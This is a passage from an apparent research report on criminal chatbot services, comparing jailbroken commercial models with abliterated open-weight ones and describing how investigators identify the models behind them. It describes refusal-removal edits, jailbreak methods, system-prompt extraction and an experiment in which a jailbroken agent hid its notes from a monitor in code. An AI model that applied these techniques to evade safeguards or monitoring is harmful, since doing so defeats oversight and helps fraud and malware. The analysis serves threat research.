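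| Gemma | 88.3% → 89.3% | 61.4% → 66.1% | 26.6% → 0.6% |
| OLMo | 83.2% → 84.1% | 21.5% → 58.3% | 13.3% → 10.8% |
| Mistral Small | 55.7% → 73.6% | 14.5% → 13.2% | 4.9% → 4.2% |
| Qwen, small models | 72.1% → 88.5% | 24.8% → 42.1% | 4.7% → 18.9% |

Young found that safeguards have not become uniformly harder to remove in newer releases. OLMo is the clearest case of removal becoming harder. Its two releases refused almost equally often before editing, but direction-based edits left far more refusal in the newer one. The newer editing method showed no such increase for OLMo, and it removed nearly all refusal from the newer Gemma. The newer Mistral Small was no harder to edit with either method.

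Other differences in the table are less reliable than they look. The newer Qwen models refused more requests before editing, which explains much of the refusal that remained after direction-based edits. The choice of prompts also mattered, because Gemma's small increase under direction-based edits came entirely from 200 requests for malicious code. On the other prompts, the newer Gemma was slightly easier to edit.

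Chance also affected the results substantially. When Young reran the search on the small Qwen models from a different random starting point, the refusal rates moved by a median of 9.4 percentage points. The apparent increase under the newer method, from 4.7% to 18.9%, disappeared. Only OLMo's increase under direction-based edits exceeded both of Young's estimates of this variation.

A determined person could also get lower refusal rates than these. Other people had already published edited versions of some of these models. One version of the newer Qwen refused 1.4% of the prompts, compared with 14.0% for the best of Young's edits, and one version of the newer OLMo refused 0.7%, compared with 10.8%. Both had about the same general abilities as the original models. So newer safety training can make a standard edit less effective, but it has not stopped people from uncensoring these models.

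### Permanent and easy to copy

An edited model is a set of files, so its owner can copy it or upload it for others to use. Lermen and colleagues point out that a developer cannot recall a released model that it later finds too dangerous.

Estimates of how many uncensored models are publicly available depend on what the researchers count. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored", "unlock" and "roleplay", and found 8,608 repositories, most holding one model, with 43.1 million downloads by September 2025. Because the search was this broad, some of these models may have had little to do with removing safeguards. The total also counts repackaged copies of the same model separately.

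10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original uncensored models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies that run more easily on ordinary computers. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR story from May, gives a narrower count of more than 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024.

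Much of the recent growth in uncensored models comes from automation. Abliteration used to require some knowledge of a model's internals, but a free tool released in late 2025 reduced it to a single command. According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 original uncensored models per month before the tool's release and about 338 per month afterward.

These models are hard to remove from circulation because different people usually do the editing and the repackaging, so deleting the original leaves copies in other accounts and formats. But three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, and one of those accounts, which made 936, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. The public supply may therefore be more fragile than it looks from the totals, although anyone who had already downloaded those models still has them.

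### Lawful uses

Uncensored models are not inherently criminal. The people WYSU quotes mention their use in cybersecurity research, catching criminals, and police simulations of possible terrorist attacks. The developer of the abliteration tool compares AI to a search engine and objects to a few companies deciding what everyone else may ask.

Removing the safeguards can also reduce mistaken refusals, in which a safety-trained model refuses a harmless request that merely sounds dangerous. Young tested 350 such requests, and mistaken refusals fell significantly in 41 of the 42 edited models.

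10a Labs examined 1,643 public software projects that use or recommend uncensored models. It classified 25% as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The other 75% could serve lawful or harmful ends. General chatbots made up 37% of the projects, cybersecurity tools 16% and document-processing tools 16%, while others offered sexual role-play and storytelling. These figures don't measure what share of actual use is criminal, because criminals have good reason not to publish their code and someone can write a scam letter with a general chatbot.

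### How removal fails

Many models sold or shared as uncensored still refuse some requests. Sokhansanj tested 20 of them on unsafe prompts, and they complied fully or partly 80.0% of the time on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. The failures included refusals, technical errors and nonsensical answers, which are no more useful to a customer than refusals.

The people who make these models may not know how often the models refuse. Abliteration tools commonly measure refusals by counting stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". In Young's tests, the refusal rates from these counts differed from the judge's by an average of 7 percentage points per model, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. The counts can miss refusals that don't use a stock phrase, and can include answers that comply but add a disclaimer. An uploader's claim of a low refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that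 the model rarely refuses.

An edit can also fail or damage the model. After one of Young's edits, a Gemma model refused 90.1% of the harmful prompts, up from 89.3%. A different edit to the same model reduced refusals but cut its score on a programming test by 53 points. Damage on that scale was unusual, but some side effects are harder to notice. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) found that edited models made more optimistic bets than the originals when given the same evidence.

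Finally, an uncensored model doesn't improve when the original model's developer releases a better one. The new version refuses again until someone edits it, and the method that worked on its predecessor may work less well. Volkov notes that a good uncensored version of the largest Llama 3 model appeared only 20 days after the original. In the meantime, a seller can keep renting out the old version.

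## What does each route cost, and how much ability is lost?

Lost ability matters as much as price, because a model that has stopped refusing may still give poor answers. A jailbreak prompt can make the model's answers worse, and editing a model's weights to remove refusals can also weaken its other abilities. The open-weight models that people edit are weaker than the best commercial ones even before editing.

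### Early evidence that jailbroken models answer worse

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) showed that a jailbreak can stop a model from refusing without producing a useful answer. Researchers used to count any response that wasn't a refusal as a success, which made jailbreaks look more effective than they were. An earlier paper had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 for translating requests into Scots Gaelic, but when Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, most of the answers were empty or incoherent.

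Their own scoring method gives a refusal zero and grades any other answer on its content:

score = (1 − *refused*) × (*specific* + *convincing*) / 2

Here *refused* is 0 or 1, and the other two grades run from 0 to 1. An answer that agrees to help but contains nothing specific or convincing scores zero, the same as a refusal. Souly and colleagues checked the method against human grades for 1,361 answers. Checking only for refusal phrases overstated harmfulness by an average of 0.48 on the 0-to-1 scale, while the new method overstated it by 0.01.

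A low score could still mean that the model was withholding a better answer, so the researchers ran two experiments in which willingness could not affect the result. In the first, they applied 37 jailbreaks to 313 harmful requests and gave them to Dolphin, a version of Mixtral fine-tuned to remove its safeguards. Dolphin answers such requests anyway, so a jailbreak can only change how well it answers. In the second, they applied the same jailbreaks to harmless exam questions and gave them to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals in safety-trained models tended to produce worse answers. Adding a jailbreak prompt to a model that is already uncensored can therefore make its answers worse.

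But a careful attacker would use a better jailbreak than the average one. When Souly and colleagues picked the best of the 37 for each request, the three safety-trained models they tested scored between 0.95 and 0.99. No single method averaged more than 0.74, and the strongest ones used another language model to tailor the wording to each request. A wrapper that attaches the same prompt to every request can neither pick the best method for each one nor tailor the wording.

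### How to measure lost ability without an answer key

Harmful answers are hard to grade because judging whether instructions for a weapon would work takes an expert, and even an expert can't tell how good the answer would have been if the model didn't refuse such requests. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers.

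They did this in three ways. They told a model in its system prompt not to answer questions on a subject such as biology, they fine-tuned models to refuse questions on the subject, and they reworded school mathematics problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking, which triggered Claude 3.5 Haiku's existing refusals. Rewording might itself make a problem harder, so they also wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems the model could solve in that form.

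They then jailbroke the models and marked the answers. If *A*₀ is the model's accuracy before anyone taught it to refuse, and *A*ⱼ is its accuracy on the questions it answers under the jailbreak, then

jailbreak tax = (*A*₀ − *A*ⱼ) / *A*₀

Refusals don't count toward *A*ⱼ, so the tax measures only the loss of quality. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. The tax was up to 91% under PAIR, an attack in which another language model rewrites the request until the target model answers it. At a 91% tax, accuracy falls to about 8%.

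Other attacks, such as filling the prompt with many examples of a model complying, largely preserved accuracy, although in one test that attack got an answer less than 20% of the time. In general, an attack's success rate did not predict how much it reduced accuracy. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, two attacks got past the refusals more than 99% of the time, and the largest loss of accuracy from any attack was 26%.

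PAIR was among the best methods in Souly and colleagues' tests and the worst in these. The kind of question probably explains much of the difference. A mathematics problem has one right answer and can't be solved if a rewrite drops a number or a condition, but a request for a persuasive scam letter can be reworded a lot and still work.

### Stronger models lose less

Nikolić and colleagues tested Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found no sign that larger models lost less ability. More recent evidence suggests that they do. In a study for Anthropic, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of harmless biology and science questions. For each jailbreak they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result, as a persistent attacker might.

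Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy when jailbroken. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it could reason at length before answering. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Haiku fell from 64.6% to 39.1% and Opus from 92.4% to 87.3%. The jailbroken Opus outscored an unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5, a mid-range model, on all five question sets.

The two papers may disagree because they tested different kinds of attack. Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 encode the request, in one case as a series of chess openings, so the model has to decode it before answering. Zhu and colleagues found that decoding success closely tracked accuracy, and that Opus 4.5 could read codes that Haiku could not. The heaviest losses in the earlier paper came from rewriting, and a more capable model can't recover information that a rewrite has removed.

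The relevant results for most wrappers are probably those for jailbreaks written in ordinary language, such as role play and false instructions. With these, the losses dropped to single digits from Sonnet 4 upward. The hidden text ThreatDown found in Kriminal seems to be this type. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated attack AISI announced in February, reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only 2% and evaded Anthropic's biology classifier on 92% to 100% of a small set of harmful requests. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on jailbreaks to make a model less useful.

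Longer prompts reduced the model's ability more and cost more to run. The median jailbreak in the set added almost 4,700 tokens to each question, which the account holder pays for.

The losses may be much larger when a model works as an agent. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues gave open-ended biology tasks to a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training. Under nine jailbreaks, its average score fell by 40% from a baseline of 58.6%. When a jailbreak used a code, they told the agent to write its notes and messages in that code so that a monitor could not read them. The agent only partly followed this instruction, and they had not optimized the attacks for this kind of work, so a skilled attacker might lose less. In OpenAI's cyber test, a jailbroken GPT-5.6 Sol with blocking turned off solved almost as many tasks as usual, which shows that large losses are not inevitable.

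All of these experiments use harmless questions as stand-ins for harmful ones. Zhu and colleagues also studied only Claude models, and most of their 28 jailbreaks don't get past current classifiers.

### What altering the weights costs

Fine-tuning seems to do little damage when someone does it well. Nikolić and colleagues tested this by training the Llama models to answer questions they had been taught to refuse, and the models kept most of their accuracy in both biology and mathematics. This was a favorable case because the training data consisted of correct answers in the same subjects and the researchers had only recently added the refusals. Dolphin is closer to what people download. Souly and colleagues report that it often gave high-quality answers to harmful requests, but they did not compare it with the original Mixtral.

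Abliteration is said to remove refusal and leave everything else alone. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, from July 2026, tested this with a task unrelated to refusal. Models from the Gemma and Qwen families read the same analysts' notes on 60 companies listed in Warsaw and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the following week. Each model made five predictions per company per week for 18 weeks, and together they made 21,600. The two unedited models made half of these and never refused, so any change in the edited models was a side effect.

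Both edited models bet on a rise more often than their originals did, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. The market rose over the whole period, but the gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell. Both edited models also wrote longer justifications with fewer words expressing uncertainty.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the edited models' stated confidence fell by only 0.008 in Gemma but rose by 0.109 in Qwen, so a side effect seen in one model family may not appear in another. None of the four models, edited or unedited, showed any skill at predicting prices, and the edited ones could still follow the required format. Editing had therefore changed their tendencies without making them obviously worse.

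The evidence is narrow because one person or group made both edited models, and the study used a single task, in Polish, with the model in the role of a fund's research director. Extra optimism seems unlikely to spoil a phishing email. It could matter for an agent that has to judge whether a stolen password is worth trying or whether a defender has noticed the agent, but nobody has shown this.

The edited Gemma in the study came with an outdated template for arranging the system prompt and messages, which garbled the instructions. The author noticed only after checking the text token by token, and had to rerun that part of the experiment. People who download a model to write malware are unlikely to be as careful, and may blame the editing for faults caused by a bad template.

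### How far open-weight models lag behind

Even a well-edited uncensored model inherits the limits of the open-weight model it came from. The research organization Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones, whose weights are private, by an average of four months since January. The gap on its index of general ability was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

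The lag is longer for hacking. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack, it got about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. CAISI, AISI's US government counterpart, also judged GLM-5.2 probably the strongest open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release, but well behind the best closed American models. The latest estimate listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, from October, puts its successor, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind.

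Tests with public questions may overstate the ability of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag closed ones by 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not.

A person with an ordinary gaming computer is further behind, because the leading open-weight models don't fit on it. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year.

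But a wrapper may not use the best closed model either. Grok 4, released in July 2025, scores about 147 on Epoch's index. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released nine months later, scores about 152, and GPT-5.5 about 158. The margins of error overlap, and xAI has since released newer versions of Grok. Still, a seller who can only jailbreak an older or weaker commercial model may offer no more ability than a free open-weight model.

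A model that is half a year behind can still do harm. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

### What it costs to run one

The main cost of running a free open-weight model is hardware. At 8 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters just fits on a single graphics card with 96 gigabytes of memory. Such cards typically rented for about $1.40 an hour in mid-November 2026, according to overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices*. A model with 400 billion parameters needs about 400 gigabytes, plus room for the conversation, so it requires something like a machine with eight Nvidia H100s, data-center chips with 80 gigabytes each.

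H100 rental prices vary a good deal. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that actual deals in mid-October were at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. Amazon charges $47.757 an hour for a whole machine, or $5.97 per chip, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026.

Suppose that moderate use means four hours a day for 30 days, or 120 hours, and that the user shuts the machine down in between:

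- The single card costs 120 × $1.40 = $168 a month.
- Eight H100s at the transaction price cost 120 × 8 × $2.74 ≈ $2,630.
- The same machine costs about $3,390 at the median advertised price and $5,730 at Amazon.

These sums leave out storage, the time to load the model, and anything extra the user pays to stay anonymous. They also apply only if the model fits. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need about 1,400 gigabytes of memory even at 4 bits, which would take at least three of the large machines.

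Sharing a machine lowers the cost per person. Running the eight-H100 machine all month (720 hours) costs about $15,780 at the transaction price, which is hard to justify for one person writing emails. Split among 200 subscribers, the number WormGPT's maker claimed, that is $79 each. The single card costs about $1,010 for the month, or $5 each if split the same way. Whether one machine could serve 200 people depends on how many use it at once, but criminals who each need a model for a few minutes a day have an obvious reason to share one.

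Paying a hosting company by the token is cheaper still. AISI calculated that an attempt at its simulated network attack, using 100 million tokens, would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' own prices. These prices are for the original models, not uncensored versions. That may not matter much for hacking, because safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests of the open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, and AISI asked again. However, the hosting company can see a criminal's requests and close the account.

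### Skill, time and secrecy

Copying a public jailbreak takes no skill, but replacing one that has stopped working can take an expert hours. Someone who downloads a ready-made uncensored model has to do only ordinary computer administration, such as renting a machine, installing software and choosing a version that isn't broken. This is easy for a programmer but may put off a fraudster who has never used a command line.

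An uncensored model is the most private option, particularly when it runs on the user's own computer, because the requests stay on that machine. A rented machine is less private because the rental company controls the hardware and has a record of the account and payment. A jailbroken commercial model is the least private because every request goes to the AI company.

### When the weaker model is the better choice

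A rough calculation shows how the losses trade off. Say that a commercial model can complete a fraction *s* of the tasks someone cares about, and an uncensored model that never refuses can complete a smaller fraction *w*. If the jailbreak works on a fraction *c* of the tasks and imposes a tax *t*, the commercial model is the better choice when

*c* × *s* × (1 − *t*) > *w*

In an example with invented numbers, *s* = 80% and *w* = 60%. If the tax is 8%, close to what Opus 4.6 lost on exam questions, the jailbreak has to work on at least 82% of the tasks for the jailbroken model to match the uncensored one. If the tax is 40%, as in the preliminary agent test, the jailbroken model completes at most 48% of the tasks, so the uncensored model does better even if the jailbreak never fails.

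The formula penalizes a refusal and a bad answer equally, but a bad answer is worse because it may look right. Anyone can see a refusal and try again, while a buyer who can't write malware probably can't tell why faulty code doesn't work. Lost ability therefore matters more to an unskilled user than to a skilled one, who can spot and fix errors and so get by with a weaker model.

The weaker model is usually good enough for phishing emails, scam scripts and translations. Extra ability adds little once the text is convincing, so criminals choose based on reliability, privacy and price. Commercial models are also easier to jailbreak for these purposes than for cyberattacks or weapons, so either route will often work.

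The stronger model has the advantage when the weaker one can't do the task. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of AISI's 32-step attack and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked hacking ability or the ability to carry through a long plan, but compliance wouldn't make up for either. However, AI companies concentrate their classifiers and account reviews on this sort of work. To benefit from the stronger model, an attacker needs a jailbreak that works for the whole task, doesn't weaken the model too much and goes unnoticed. A few experts can manage this for a while. For most other people who want help with hacking, a model that is half a year behind and doesn't refuse looks like the better choice.

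| | Jailbroken commercial model | Uncensored open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to set up | Nothing for a public prompt that still works; from about $58 to more than $14,000 to find a new one with FAR.AI's toolkit | Nothing for a ready-made model; under $5 of computing to edit one with 70 billion parameters |
| Cost to run | Fees per token, including for the jailbreak text | At four hours a day, about $170 a month for a small machine or $2,600 for a large one |
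| Skill | None to copy a prompt, a lot to find one for a well-defended model | Basic computer administration; more to edit a model and check the result |
| Time | Minutes to many hours of expert work, repeated after each fix | Little for an existing version; a wait of days or weeks after a new release |
| Secrecy | The AI company receives every request | Complete on the user's own computer, weaker on a rented one |
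| Durability | Ends with a patch, a ban or the model's retirement | Permanent, but the model becomes outdated |
| Refusals | Vary by request, and classifiers may block the answer | Rare in good versions, common in poor ones |
| Quality of answers | Up to the best available, minus a loss that ranges from almost nothing to most of the model's accuracy | About four months behind in general and six to seven in hacking, with side effects that vary by model |

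## What is running behind the services on sale?

A subscriber sees only a chat window and a brand name, and has to take the seller's word for which model produces the answers. Sellers have reason to lie, because a customer who learns that a "custom criminal model" is really Grok with a jailbreak prompt may stop paying. Investigators therefore have to identify the model independently, and some of their methods are much better than others.

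### How investigators identify a backend model

Source code is usually the best evidence an outsider can get, because a program that passes requests to a model has to specify which model to use. Some sellers sell the code itself. Other code leaks, and part of it may be visible on a seller's website, since a browser has to download a site's code to display the page. However, the code only shows how the service was set up when the investigator obtained it.

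Next, the investigator uses the chatbot and records the network traffic to and from their own computer. If the page contacts the AI company directly, as BlackhatGPT's did, the traffic shows whose model the service uses. More often, the page contacts the seller's server, which then contacts the model out of the investigator's view. The visible traffic may include a label with the model's name, but the seller wrote that label, so it may be false.

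Statistical attribution compares a chatbot's writing with that of known models. In *Malla*, the 2024 study of underground listings, four researchers at Indiana University Bloomington used it on three services. They gave each of six candidate models 20 requests for malicious code, repeating each request six times at each of 21 randomness settings. They trained a classifier on the 15,114 answers to predict which model wrote a piece of text. In testing, its precision and recall were both 0.87, meaning that 87% of its attributions to a model were right and that it correctly identified 87% of each model's answers.

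This method can only identify models on its list of candidates. A classifier with six choices has to pick one of them, even if the service runs on a different model. That was a modest problem in 2023, but thousands of uncensored models are now available, and nobody could test them all.

Asking the chatbot which model it is proves little. A language model can't inspect its own weights, so its answer comes from its training text or its system prompt. An open-weight model may call itself ChatGPT because it was trained on ChatGPT's answers, and a seller can put any name in the system prompt.

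Asking for the system prompt works better, because the model has that text in its input. The Indiana researchers tried a well-known extraction trick on 143 chatbots whose prompts they could already read. It succeeded 93% of the time, and the recovered text was close to the original, though not always identical. Investigators also repeat the question, since an invented prompt would probably change between attempts. But even a genuine prompt identifies the backend only if the seller mentioned it there.

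An AI company can also check its own records, which are better evidence than any of these, but it usually does so only after someone else has reported the service.

### Fourteen services in 2023

*Malla* is still the most thorough study of this market. The researchers searched 13,353 listings posted between November 2022 and October 2023 and found 25 that advertised criminal chatbots. The 25 listings covered 14 services and came from 11 vendors, one of whom posted 11 of them. The earliest appeared on Hack Forums on 12 April 2023.

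The researchers then tried to obtain all 14. They got nine, two as free trial copies and seven by paying. At least three of the ten services they paid for took cryptocurrency and never sent access: WormGPT, FraudGPT and BlackhatGPT. DarkBERT's seller became suspicious when the researchers asked what the product could do, and refused to sell.

| Service | Listed in 2023 | Price | What the researchers found | Evidence |
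|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGPT | April | 10 Hack Forums tokens | Jailbreak prompts | Sample |
| MakerGPT | April | 10 Hack Forums tokens | Jailbreak prompts | Sample |
| XXXGPT | July | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 with a jailbreak prompt | Page hosting the chatbot |
| WolfGPT | July | $150 | OpenAI's Davinci-002 | Source code |
| Evil-GPT | August | $10 | OpenAI's Davinci-003 | Source code |
| BadGPT | August | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | Network traffic |
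| EscapeGPT | August | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5 with a jailbreak prompt | Traffic and statistical attribution |
| DarkGPT | No date given | $0.78 for 50 messages | Davinci-003 | Its own claim and statistical attribution |
| FreedomGPT | No date given | $10 for 100 messages | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored, an open-weight model | Its public code and statistical attribution |
| WormGPT | July | €109 a month | Paid, no access | None |
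| FraudGPT | July | €90 a month | Paid, no access | None |
| BlackhatGPT | August | $199 a month | Paid, no access | None |
| DarkBERT | August | $90 a month | Seller refused | None |
| DarkBARD | August | $80 a month | No sample | None |

*Malla* classes the two Davinci models as uncensored, which can mislead because their weights were private and customers' requests went to OpenAI. These older OpenAI models answered harmful requests without a jailbreak, and the code of WolfGPT and Evil-GPT added no prompt. Of the seven services whose backend the researchers identified, six depended on OpenAI and only FreedomGPT used an open-weight model.

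When OpenAI retired both Davinci models on 4 January 2024, WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working. BadGPT and EscapeGPT also disappeared, because the sites hosting them shut down. By March 2024 only four of the nine services still worked, yet 24 of the 25 advertisements were still up. Counting advertisements to measure this market would therefore include many services that no longer work.

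### Public chatbots and their prompts

The researchers also studied free chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two websites where anyone can publish a chatbot by adding instructions to an existing model. They searched for suspicious names and descriptions, then sent each candidate a set of malicious requests, repeating each request three times. A chatbot counted as malicious if at least one of the three responses to a request was usable. They found 198 malicious chatbots, of which 184 could write malicious code, 80 could write phishing emails and 31 could build phishing pages.

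Of these, 174 ran on GPT-3.5, 16 on versions of Anthropic's Claude, six on GPT-4, and two on the open-weight Pygmalion-13B. The split partly reflects which models the two websites offered, so it is weak evidence of what a seller with a free choice would use.

The services and the public chatbots together used eight backend models and 182 different jailbreak prompts. The researchers read 127 on the chatbots' pages, extracted 52 by asking the chatbots, and got three from paid services. Many resembled prompts that people share openly. The hidden prompt in EscapeGPT, for example, was similar to one in a public collection. The researchers also found that public prompts could produce malicious content much like that of the paid services.

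Malicious chatbots on FlowGPT averaged about 10,600 uses each, compared with about 3,800 for 100 popular ordinary ones, though a few very popular malicious chatbots could account for the higher average. In late 2023, the researchers reported all 198 malicious chatbots, 125 on Poe and 73 on FlowGPT, to the platforms. When they checked again, 87 on Poe and 63 on FlowGPT were still available.

### The money that went to WormGPT

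The researchers found two cryptocurrency addresses that WormGPT used for payments, one for Bitcoin and one for Ethereum. Between 20 July and 12 September 2023, the addresses received 84 payments totalling $28,325, in amounts that matched the advertised prices.

WormGPT's maker claimed 200 customers, more than twice the number of payments. Some customers may have paid earlier or by other means, or he may have exaggerated. The period also runs five weeks past the day he stopped selling, and the researchers themselves paid for WormGPT and received nothing. Some of the $28,325 may therefore have come from people who never received a chatbot.

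### What the 2023 services could produce

The researchers sent 31 malicious requests, three times each, to each of the nine services they had obtained. They checked whether the code compiled, whether the emails were easy to read, whether the web pages loaded, and whether common detection tools missed the results.

EscapeGPT did best at malware. Its code compiled 67% of the time, and VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs, flagged none of it. DarkGPT's rate was 65% and XXXGPT's was 5%. WolfGPT wrote the best phishing emails, two-thirds of which passed all the checks, including a spam filter. They may have done well because they were short, averaging 67 words compared with 196 for the other services, and so contained fewer of the words the filter looks for. Only EscapeGPT reliably produced phishing pages that loaded in a browser.

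Price did not indicate quality. BadGPT cost $120 a month and its code compiled 22% of the time, while Evil-GPT cost $10 and its code compiled 57% of the time.

Code can compile and evade antivirus programs without being useful to a criminal. Two security professionals reviewed 30 of the malware samples that had passed both checks and judged 26 to be actually malicious. The results for exploits were much worse. The researchers asked for programs to attack two known flaws in a call-center system, and set up a vulnerable copy to test them on. Of 50 programs, 22 compiled and none worked. Most of those that compiled only printed a description of the flaw or fetched a web page about it.

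The phishing material was also less convincing than what criminals already had. In a survey of 83 Americans, participants correctly identified 78% of the chatbots' phishing emails and 69% of older ones written without AI. For phishing pages, the figures were 73% and 58%. Participants were suspicious in general, mistaking around four in ten of the genuine emails and pages for phishing. They also saw no sender addresses or web addresses, which often reveal a real scam.

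The researchers looked for the services' output in real attacks and found none. They compared it with VirusTotal's records, 71 recent phishing emails and 36,343 phishing pages. This was a weak test because the malware comparison could only find exact copies, and a chatbot rarely writes the same program twice.

These results are now mainly a baseline, since the models behind the services are obsolete and current ones write much better code.

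### Newer services that rent commercial models

ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* has the best evidence about a recent wrapper, Kriminal. The researchers read the code that the site sends to visitors' browsers and found a list of suppliers, each with a link to the page where Kriminal's operators top up their credit. The main engine is Grok. The list also includes Tavily, which provides web search, and OpenRouter, which passes requests to many models and which Kriminal uses for Mistral Large and Llama 3.3. For long documents, Kriminal offers Anthropic's Claude under another name, at 15 cents a message instead of the usual 10. The code does not show how the operators get access to Claude.

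Kriminal therefore has several backend models, at least one of them open-weight, though Grok is the main one. The list of suppliers in the code doesn't show that requests actually reached xAI. But the operators had no obvious reason to invent a list that few customers would see and that contradicted their advertising.

ThreatDown also asked the chatbot which model it was, and it answered Grok 4, but the code lists only versions of Grok 3. The operators may have upgraded without updating the list, or the chatbot may have been wrong. Its answer matched the code on the company but not the model, which is a good reason to treat such answers as suggestive at most, as ThreatDown does.

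Kriminal has a limited free tier and four paid ones: $12.99 a month for about 200 messages, $34.99 for 600, $59.99 for 1,200 and $99 for 1,800. That is 5 to 6.5 cents a message. It also sells extras, such as a file of publicly available information about a target for 55 to 90 cents.

Xanthorox cost far more, at $300 a month or $2,500 a year for an advanced package. Its developer announced it on Telegram in October 2024 and began advertising it on darknet forums in February 2025, but insisted it was for ethical hacking and research. The developer claimed that Xanthorox ran custom-built models on dedicated servers and used no outside AI company. SiliconANGLE (2025) repeated the claim that it had five separate models, each for a different kind of work.

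Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo reached a different conclusion in *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*. The chatbot readily gave them its system prompt, with the same text each time they asked. Much of the prompt told the model to ignore restrictions, and they wondered why someone with full control of a custom model would need that. When they asked about the backend, the chatbot answered that it was Gemini Pro, a Google model that runs only on Google's own systems. They inferred the version from its answer about how much text it could process at once.

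This would be weak evidence on its own, but Sancho and colleagues sent their findings to Google, which confirmed that Xanthorox had been accessing its models in violation of its policies. Google's confirmation does not establish which version Xanthorox used, or whether it also used other companies' models.

When Sancho and colleagues tested Xanthorox, it wrote clear, effective malicious code. But it lacked information about fairly recent software vulnerabilities, and its internet access option produced only an error message. They suggest that the developer avoided web browsing because visits to malicious sites might have alerted Google. If so, the lack of web access was a limitation of Xanthorox's design and not of wrappers in general, since Kriminal buys its web search from a separate company.

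The evidence that a WormGPT variant advertised in February 2025 ran on Grok is weaker. Simonovich got the chatbot to disclose its system prompt and to name Grok as the model behind it. A few days later the seller had added instructions not to reveal the prompt, which suggests that the disclosed text was genuine and that somebody was maintaining it. But the evidence for Grok is largely the chatbot's own answer, with no code, traffic records or confirmation from xAI.

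### Open-weight models under other names

Simonovich had better evidence for the second WormGPT variant, which appeared in October 2024 and had a Telegram channel with about 7,500 members. Its system prompt referred to Mixtral by name. The chatbot also gave technical details that match Mixtral's design, such as the number of "experts" (specialized parts of the network) that process each token. Simonovich had high confidence that the model was Mixtral. The prompt is stronger evidence than the technical details, because the model could have learned those from published descriptions of Mixtral. It is still unclear whether the seller ran Mixtral on a private server or paid a hosting company to run it.

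The clearest case of an open-weight backend comes from Russia. Коммерсантъ's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) reports that the security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University analyzed the leaked source code of one service. They found an open model from the French company Mistral that based its answers on public articles about cybersecurity. More than 4,000 people had registered for the service, and about 200 had paid.

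The system prompt instructed the model to act as an AI without restrictions. The seller also advertised automatic port scanning, which looks for ways into a network, and malware that changes form to avoid detection, but neither feature existed. The researchers found prices of $60 to $700 for general-purpose models sold this way.

This service is hard to classify. It had a real model behind it, whereas FraudGPT took the Indiana researchers' money and sent nothing. But the seller had made up its main selling points, and it isn't clear whether telling the model to play an unrestricted AI was enough to stop it from refusing requests.

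This service and the Mixtral variant also show that a prompt telling the model to ignore its restrictions doesn't prove that the backend is a commercial model. A seller may also need such a prompt for an open-weight model that still refuses some requests. Sancho and colleagues' suspicion about Xanthorox turned out to be right, but the same suspicion would have been wrong about these two.

Luciferus is the least certain of the three, and Sophos links it to Qwen with low confidence. According to Markovic, the seller advertised it on the Exploit forum at $35, $55 and $75 a month, while the service's website listed three tiers with different names at $22, $34.75 and $47.14. The forum ad also offered a private model trained on the buyer's data, which the website didn't mention. Sophos noted the discrepancy but could not explain it.

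Reused models are common in other collections too. Red Hot Cyber describes a repository of criminal chatbots, compiled by a researcher named Vincenzi, in which many services differ only in name and appearance. These services run on modified commercial models or crudely retrained open ones. Some are former leading models that still write convincing text and working scripts, although their developers have since released better ones.

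### Services nobody has identified

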